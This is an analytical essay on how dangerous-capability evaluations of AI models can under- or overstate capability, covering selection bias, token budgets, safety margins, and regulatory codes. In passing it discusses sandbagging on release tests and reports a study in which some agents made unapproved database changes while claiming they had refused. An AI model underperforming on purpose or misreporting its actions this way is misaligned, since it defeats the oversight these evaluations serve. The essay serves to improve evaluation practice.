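Suppose an evaluator tries ten methods on 50 tasks, and every method has a true success rate of 30%. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true rate, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

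If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 10 points, above the true rate. The evaluator can therefore expect a best score of about 40%. The chance that at least one method scores 40% or more is about 59%, even though the methods are equally good.

The errors are not fully independent in practice, because every method attempts the same tasks. If the 50 tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which does not help any one method win. If each pair of methods has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess falls to

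1.54 × 6.5 × √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the excess is about 7 points, and the expected best score is 37%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyses the same effect on Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. If a company submits N identical versions of a model and reports only the best score, the paper estimates the expected gain as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error. For 50 versions and a standard error of 6.34 Arena points, this gives 17.7 points. However, the formula is accurate only for very large N, and the exact gain for 50 versions is about 14 points. In the example with ten methods, the formula would give an excess of 14 percentage points instead of the correct 10.

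On real benchmarks, the effect is usually smaller. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 benchmarks are inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, 173 entries had attempted 500 programming tasks. Xu and colleagues drew 268 of the tasks at random, ranked the entries on them, and recorded how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. This correction lowered the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

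That correction of 0.9 points is small, but Xu and colleagues found that it was larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Each entry in their data combines a model with a scaffold, so the same reasoning applies to an evaluator who tries one model in many scaffolds. The correction might be smaller in that case, since results from the same model are probably more strongly correlated.

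The simplest way to avoid this inflation is to choose the method on one set of tasks and measure its score on another. In the example with ten equal methods, the winner's expected score on new tasks is 30%. METR already does this when it chooses a scaffold on a separate development set. Larger test sets also help, but it takes four times as many tasks to halve the inflation. Keeping the tasks private does not help, because the error comes from chance.

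Picking the best result also exaggerates measured elicitation gaps. An evaluator who compared the best of the ten equal methods with the first one tried would, on average, find a gap of 10 points, even though the true gap is zero. Researchers who report large uplift after trying many settings therefore need new test tasks as much as evaluators do.

### Gaps that remain after a serious attempt

The second premise is almost certainly true as stated. Among hundreds of tasks, a better prompt or a larger budget would have helped on some. But this is a weak claim, and a critic of a particular evaluation needs evidence about that evaluation.

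The best evidence that an evaluation underestimates a model is a score that was still rising at the largest budget tested, as happened for every model in AISI's capture-the-flag exercises. A score that stayed flat as the budget grew, as on HealthBench, is weaker evidence that the evaluation does not underestimate the model.

Too few attempts can also hide an ability. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) repeatedly ran AI agents on 20 tasks in simulated business software and checked the database after each run for serious damage outside the task. One task required the agent to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Among 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. In a separate set of models, the figure was 57.5%, based on only five combinations.

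The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Khurdi measured the agents' propensity, or what they tended to do, but the arithmetic also applies to rare successes on a capability test. One run per task gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate, but it underestimates how many tasks a model could solve for someone who can try again.

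Khurdi also found an error that more attempts would not fix. Models from one developer sometimes made the unapproved change while stating that they had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, so the evaluation would have underestimated the danger even though the elicitation had succeeded.

### Gaps on the tasks that matter

A gap of 30 points on a maths exam has little bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Gaps may be larger on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones, for three reasons. Safety training specifically teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. A small token budget cuts off long tasks first, and many serious attacks are long. A model that deliberately underperformed would have most reason to do so on the tests that determine whether it is released, and if it underperformed only on those tests, ordinary training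 would be less likely to remove the behaviour.

On the other hand, developers put much of their elicitation effort into dangerous capabilities. If a company fine-tunes its model for biology and hacking but uses a plain prompt for history questions, the elicitation gap may well be largest on the history questions. The evidence supports the third premise for cyber evaluations with small budgets and for biology tests on which the model refuses, but the premise is still mostly a guess for other evaluations.

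Even where a gap exists, the test may be easier than causing the harm it represents. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. Fewer than 7% of novices did so, with or without AI. Yet the trial was easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one process.

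This can offset an elicitation gap. Call the drop from a model's capability on the test to its success on the corresponding real task the transfer loss. Then

measured score − real success = transfer loss − elicitation gap.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test where its capability is 50%, and it would succeed on 20% of real targets. The elicitation gap is 20 points and the transfer loss is 30, so the measured score overstates the real success rate by 10 points. If the model would instead succeed on 45% of real targets, the transfer loss is only 5 points, and the measured score understates the real success rate by 15 points.

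There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because the elicitation gap depends on what the evaluators tried and the transfer loss depends on how closely the test resembles the real task. The balance can also change between model generations. On some benchmarks, newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a fixed budget will miss more of their ability. As a result, a test that slightly overstated the danger of older models could understate the danger of newer ones.

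The transfer loss can even be negative, because an attacker can look for the worst-defended company, and a practice network may be better defended than that company's network.

Measures other than the score have their own biases. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, notes that knowledge tests overstate risk because a model may know something hazardous but refuse to share it. Refusal rates understate risk because a model that refuses almost every request may still give usable instructions when it does answer. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. FUSE therefore reports knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately.

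### When a gap changes a decision

Underestimating a model affects a decision only if the capability threshold is above the model's measured score but no higher than its real capability. If a model scores 70% and the threshold is 50%, the developer will add safeguards whether or not the model could reach 90%. If it scores 5% and could reach 15%, the underestimate doesn't change the decision either.

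Variation between tasks matters here. Suppose a model scores 20% on each of three dangerous tasks, and a score above 40% on any of them triggers safeguards. If elicitation understates every score by 10 points, the true capabilities are all 30%, and the decision not to add safeguards is correct. If it understates only the third score, by 30 points, the average gap is still 10 points, but the third capability is 50% and the decision is wrong.

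When crossing any one threshold is enough, the largest gap is the one that matters. For a given average, the largest gap is smallest when all the gaps are equal, so uneven elicitation is more dangerous than even elicitation with the same average gap, provided that the scores and thresholds are alike. Unevenness also makes it less reliable to add the same margin to every score. Adding 10 points would fully correct the even gaps but leave the third capability's score 20 points too low in the uneven case.

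Whether the fourth premise is true of a given evaluation therefore depends on how far the score is from the threshold, how the developer combines results from several tasks, and how much room the rule leaves for error.

### Whose resources count

Two evaluators can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a score is too low, because they have different attackers in mind. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large token budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could do, while results at small budgets show what people with fewer resources could do. Reporting the whole capability curve covers both groups, but an evaluator who reports a single number needs to state whose abilities it represents.

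Developers do not always give enough detail for readers to judge whether evaluations underestimate their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that one developer also specify how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests reflect the resources of a student or of a state laboratory.

The best evidence that a model's own score can overestimate what novices achieve with it comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). All the tasks were on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with a technical background did long coding tasks, typically one each, with or without the models, and had up to 13 hours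 for the longest tasks.

With the models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as without them (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. But the models alone often did better than novices using them. The models' scores therefore overstated what these novices achieved, even though the evaluators did little to elicit the models' best performance. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they simply asked each question without examples.

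This overstatement may not last. Where a model alone does better than a novice using it, the novice could often improve by copying its answer. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Most of those who answered written questions were staff on hourly pay with no reward for good results, and someone planning an attack would presumably try harder. However, Zhang and colleagues reported some bias in the other direction, because a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. The researchers therefore ended data collection early on one of the benchmarks.

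Copying is not possible in a laboratory, where a person has to carry out instructions by hand. That probably explains much of the difference between the fourfold improvement in this study and the modest, uncertain benefit that Hong and colleagues found. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so the size of the difference means little.

Cyber evaluations can instead underestimate what a model would do for a real attacker. A hacking agent carries out most of an attack itself, so a user's lack of skill limits it less. Large token budgets are also cheap, so an evaluator who sets a small one gives the model fewer resources than almost any criminal could, and the score will understate what even an amateur could do with it.

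### Which conclusion survives

The conclusion that evaluations underestimate models could mean three different things, and the evidence for them differs greatly in strength.

The best-supported version of the claim is that evaluations often underestimate the maximum score a model could reach with a stated set of methods. This happens whenever the set includes a method that would have worked better than the ones the evaluators used. The claim is well supported for cyber tests with small token budgets and for biology tests in which a model refuses to answer. However, cheating, leaked questions or a lucky choice among methods can push a score above the maximum. Each of these errors calls for a better test, such as one with new tasks and no loopholes. Removing them makes underestimation more likely, because the remaining errors mostly lower the score.

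Whether evaluations underestimate what a realistic misuser could achieve depends on the misuser. They probably underestimate a well-funded group that can fine-tune an open model and run it for a long time, unless the evaluators did the same. They also underestimate a petty criminal if the test allowed less computing than the criminal could buy. They have probably overestimated novices in biology, at least with models from 2025. Scores on written questions overstated what the novices achieved with the models, and overstated what they could do in a laboratory even more.

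Evaluations underestimate real-world harm only if the elicitation gap is larger than the transfer loss, and hardly anyone has measured both for the same task, so the argument does not establish that they do. An underestimate is most plausible where the test closely resembles the harmful task, as with searching public code for flaws, because most of any elicitation gap would then carry over into the estimate of harm. It is least plausible for work that requires manual skill, equipment and materials, where even a perfectly elicited score may be a poor guide to whether a person would succeed.

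## How evaluators allow for an uneven gap

Developers must decide on safeguards without knowing how large the elicitation gap is on each task. They can allow for the gap by keeping a safety margin between the measured score and the capability threshold. The size of the margin needed depends on what the evaluators claim the score shows.

### Lower bounds, estimates and upper bounds

To claim a score as a lower bound on capability, evaluators have to show that the successes are genuine by ruling out cheating, leaked answers and a lucky choice among methods. They don't have to show that they elicited well. A lower bound above the threshold is enough to justify safeguards, but one below it doesn't settle whether safeguards are needed.

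To estimate what a particular actor could achieve, evaluators have to specify the actor's budget, tools, skill and access to the model's weights, then test under those conditions. They also have to withhold help that the actor would lack, such as feedback on which answers are correct. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it needs an error range.

A developer who wants to release a model without safeguards needs an upper bound on its capability, which is the hardest claim to support. The evaluators have to argue that the methods they did not try would add little. Their case is stronger if the capability curve levelled off while the model was still using its tokens, if fine-tuning on the evaluated task added nothing, or if the same methods recovered the hidden ability of password-locked models on similar tasks. Each of these results covers only one kind of task, and none is sufficient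 alone. For example, fine-tuning gpt-oss on hacking exercises produced no clear gain, but repeated attempts looked promising. Since nobody can rule out methods that don't exist yet, a credible upper bound applies to a stated actor for a limited time.

### One margin for two task families

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on capture-the-flag exercises and on written questions about hacking. A score of 50% on either would require safeguards. The model scores 38% on both, and the developer adds a 10-point safety margin to each score. Both adjusted scores are 48%, so the developer adds no safeguards.

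The evaluator also knows the slope at the end of each capability curve, g, in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the slope stays the same, an actor with k times the tested budget would reach

projected score = measured score + g × log₁₀(k).

For an actor with 20 times the budget, log₁₀(k) is about 1.30. The table shows the results (all the figures are invented).

| | Exercises | Written questions |
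|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 38% | 38% |
| Score plus the 10-point margin | 48% | 48% |
| Gain per tenfold increase in tokens | 11 points | 0.3 points |
| Projected score with 20 times the budget | 52% | 38% |
| Budget needed to reach 50% | About 12 times as large | 10⁴⁰ times as large |

The projection puts the score on the exercises over the threshold and leaves the score on the written questions almost unchanged. No uniform margin can reproduce this result, because the two measured scores are equal. A uniform margin triggers safeguards for both task families if it is above 12 points and for neither if it is below. To allow for this actor, the developer would need a margin of about 14 points on the exercises and less than half a point on the questions.

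Those margins cover only the larger budget. If each family has 100 tasks and the model attempts each task once, the standard error of a 38% score is 4.9 points. Allowing two standard errors for chance would use nearly all of the 10-point margin and leave almost nothing for elicitation. A developer who publishes a margin should state which errors it covers.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

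For capture-the-flag exercises, it is reasonable to guess that performance rises in a straight line when the token budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale, since it rose steadily up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests. Even for these exercises, projecting to 20 times the budget greatly magnifies small errors in the slope.

A twentyfold increase is about 4.3 doublings. If the evaluator measures the slope over the last doubling, each extra exercise solved in that stretch raises the projected score by 4.3 points (again with 100 exercises). Solving three more exercises gives a projected score of 51%, and solving two more gives 47%. A single exercise could therefore determine whether the model appears to cross the threshold. The slope would be more reliable with more exercises, repeated attempts, or a fit over a longer part of the curve.

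The curve may also bend, which would make a straight-line extrapolation wrong. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, and a line drawn from the rising part of such a curve would overestimate the final score. Conversely, no model completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a line drawn through the completion rates at smaller budgets would have predicted zero at every budget. Counting the steps a model finishes shows this kind of progress at smaller budgets.

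The projection also assumes that the actor uses the same method as the evaluator, so the projected 38% does not account for someone who fine-tunes the model or finds a better scaffold. The curve for the written questions may also be flat only because attempts ended early, as on HealthBench.

AISI is developing methods to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, but lists this as an open question. Evaluators could test such a method on models they have already run with 50 million tokens, by hiding the results above 2.5 million and trying to predict them. Until someone has done this for the kind of task in question, I would use the projection mainly to decide where to test further. In the example, the evaluator should run a random sample of the exercises at 20 times the budget, and use other methods for any further work on the written questions. The projected 52% is weak evidence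 that the model has crossed the threshold, but it is enough reason not to rely on the measured 38%.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute published its elicitation protocol in July 2025, because existing methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. The protocol is a checklist. In rough working order, its main points are:

1. Choose a suitable baseline and decide what kind of analysis to run.
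2. Run a small pilot study.
3. Find and fix egregious failures, and make sure that the model uses its tools properly.
4. Improve the scaffold and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.
5. Prevent leakage between the data used to improve the method and the data used for the final test, and take account of differences between them.
6. Report the results in a common format, including the methods that did not work.

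The institute reports failures mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. The record also helps with decisions, because an upper bound depends on showing which methods failed to raise the score. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has a working group to coordinate them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detailed advice on separating the data in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on the work of ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The network advises evaluators to explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70 to 80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

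With 100 exercises, this split would leave about 25 for the final score. A score of 38% on 25 exercises has a standard error of 9.7 points and a 95% range of roughly 19 to 57%, so the evaluator could not distinguish it from the 50% threshold. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large set needs a smaller share for tuning. An uneven gap makes the shortage of exercises worse because each task family needs its own tuning and final test. For a dangerous ability with only a few dozen tasks, evaluators may have to write more before they can draw strong conclusions.

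The guidance also warns that low scores can result from how a model is hosted, which better prompts cannot fix. Companies that host the same model may run it with compressed weights, a shorter context window or faulty settings, any of which can reduce its ability. Evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. The guidance does not fully cover agentic evaluations, where tools and token budgets usually matter most. Many of its practices still apply to them, but it refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design.

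### Curves and minimum informative budgets

In 2026, AISI began to report capability as a curve, testing models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising. It reports separately which tasks a model can solve at each budget and how reliably it solves them. This helps distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

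AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model's reach (the hardest tasks it can solve) has stopped rising. If a model could solve 40 tasks with 1 million tokens, 52 with 5 million, and 58 with either 20 or 50 million, the minimum informative budget would be about 20 million. The budget would differ between task families, so evaluators would use more tokens on families where reach keeps rising and save money on the rest.

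Evaluators can't assume that a token budget that was sufficient for an older model will be enough for a newer one, because newer models often gain more from extra tokens. They also can't assume that a newer model solves everything its predecessor solved. AISI found that newer models did worse on about 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Results that stop improving as the token budget grows may also start improving again later, as with the completion rates on The Last Ones. Before concluding that a budget was sufficient, evaluators should check whether the unfinished attempts were still making progress when the tokens ran out.

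### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out a way to meet them. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to a small number of companies, which the experts who led the drafting assumed to be between 5 and 15.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code commit to the following:

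- They use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The examples include changing the compute available during a test, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.
- They at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their risk scenarios.
- They match the tools and scaffolds with which they expect people to use the model.
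- They give evaluation teams enough time, computing power and engineering support, including help to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Developers must also apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, improvements in capability after the test, and safeguards that might fail. The code sets no number for the margin, which only has to be appropriate for the risk.

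Both task families in the invented example belong to one risk in the code, cyber offence, but that does not make a 10-point margin sufficient for each. If a relevant misuser has 20 times the tested budget, the developer has not matched that misuser's elicitation abilities, and the margin would have to cover the difference. The code also requires a report that justifies the margins and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the exercises, one such condition is an attacker with 12 times the tested budget. Stating it would give regulators much more information than the margin alone.

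The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the code's elicitation requirement. It describes different ways of using extra compute, including flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per task in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such differences are sensible when they reflect how performance on each kind of task changes with extra compute, but readers need to know the developers' reasons to judge whether they do.

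### How developers' frameworks scored

A frontier safety framework is a company's own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

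These grades cover far more than elicitation, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with a low score might still elicit well.

Vague thresholds are a more serious problem for safety margins. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A developer can't show that a score plus a 10-point margin stays below a threshold that has no number. The assessors also found that companies often kept discretion over important steps such as pausing development.

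Vague wording also has legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. According to the assessment, it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to elicit "as appropriate" would be harder to enforce than a promise to test at a stated budget, which would be easy to check.

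### Old models in academic papers

Policymakers also learn about AI capabilities from academic papers, many of which test models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, measured how far behind these models were using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. The researchers searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. For the 12,668 papers in the main comparison, they compared the best model in each with the best public model at the time of testing.

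The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the lag is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date for their tests, so the researchers had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median lag was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful teams who also choose newer models. Or the estimated dates for the other papers may be too late, which would exaggerate the lag.

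This lag is separate from the elicitation gap, because even perfect elicitation of an old model would not show what a new one can do. But the two errors can occur together. Of the full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. The audit includes an example of how small losses might add up, in which nine features of a test each preserve 95% of a system's performance and 63% remains (0.95⁹). This multiplication is only a rough guide, according to the audit, because the features interact. For example, a better scaffold may partly make up for missing reasoning.

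About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general, which a reader could easily take as an upper bound on AI capability. An older model's failure with a plain prompt does not support such a claim. The audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist, which would show the conditions of each test but not what a newer model would have scored.

### What outside evaluators can do with their access

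Outside evaluators often lack the access needed to support an upper bound. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. The last column of the table adds the elicitation methods each level makes possible.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | Elicitation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers to queries and minimal information | Prompts, scaffolds, larger budgets |
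| AL2 | Some internal data, such as activations, and substantial information | The same, guided by what the internal data show |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information | Activation steering and fine-tuning as well |

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the lowest level of access (AL1) for minor updates and the highest for large advances in capability, or when a release decision depends on the results. On some password-locked models, only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code, so an evaluator with AL1 access would have missed it. The same evaluator might have succeeded with prompts on a multiple-choice exam. The access an evaluator needs therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

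Evaluators also often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is far less than the 20 business days in the European code, and it leaves little time to tune methods separately for each kind of task.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A leaked fine-tuned model or a description of how to bypass safeguards could help attackers, and staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely control these risks, for instance by letting evaluators run fine-tuning through an interface without giving them the weights. That seems a sensible compromise if evaluators would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own fine-tuning results.

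In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a voluntary pledge that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The same month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators should have the same access as employees throughout development, mainly because some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, before the final version exists. Such access would also give evaluators time to learn which methods work on which tasks. Apollo is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the argument about timing does not depend on who does the testing.

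### When a result expires

A model's measured score can become outdated even if its weights never change. AISI points out that larger budgets become more affordable as token prices fall. In the invented example, the model needs about 12 times the tested budget to reach 50% on the exercises. A criminal who can afford exactly the tested budget today could afford 12 times as many tokens in about three and a half years if prices halve every year, or in about 13 months if they fall tenfold every year. A better scaffold could add the missing 12 points at once.

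Evaluators should therefore retest when prices fall substantially or someone publishes a better method, starting with the task families that respond most to elicitation and lie closest to their thresholds. The European Commission's code supports this in part. Companies must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, and normally give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. But the lighter tests don't have to meet the code's elicitation standard, so a low score on one is weak evidence that nothing has changed, while a high score is still a good reason to begin a full assessment.

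The code also exempts a developer from outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. A developer could wrongly receive this exemption if the new model makes better use of extra tokens. Suppose both models score 38% on the same budget, but the old one gains 5 points per tenfold increase in budget and the new one gains 11. With 20 times the budget, the old model would reach about 45% and the new one 52%. The code calls for a wide safety margin in these comparisons, but comparing how the two models' scores rise with budget would detect the problem directly.

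Retesting helps most when the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up both options, so its margin at release has to cover the improvements in elicitation that it expects over the following years.
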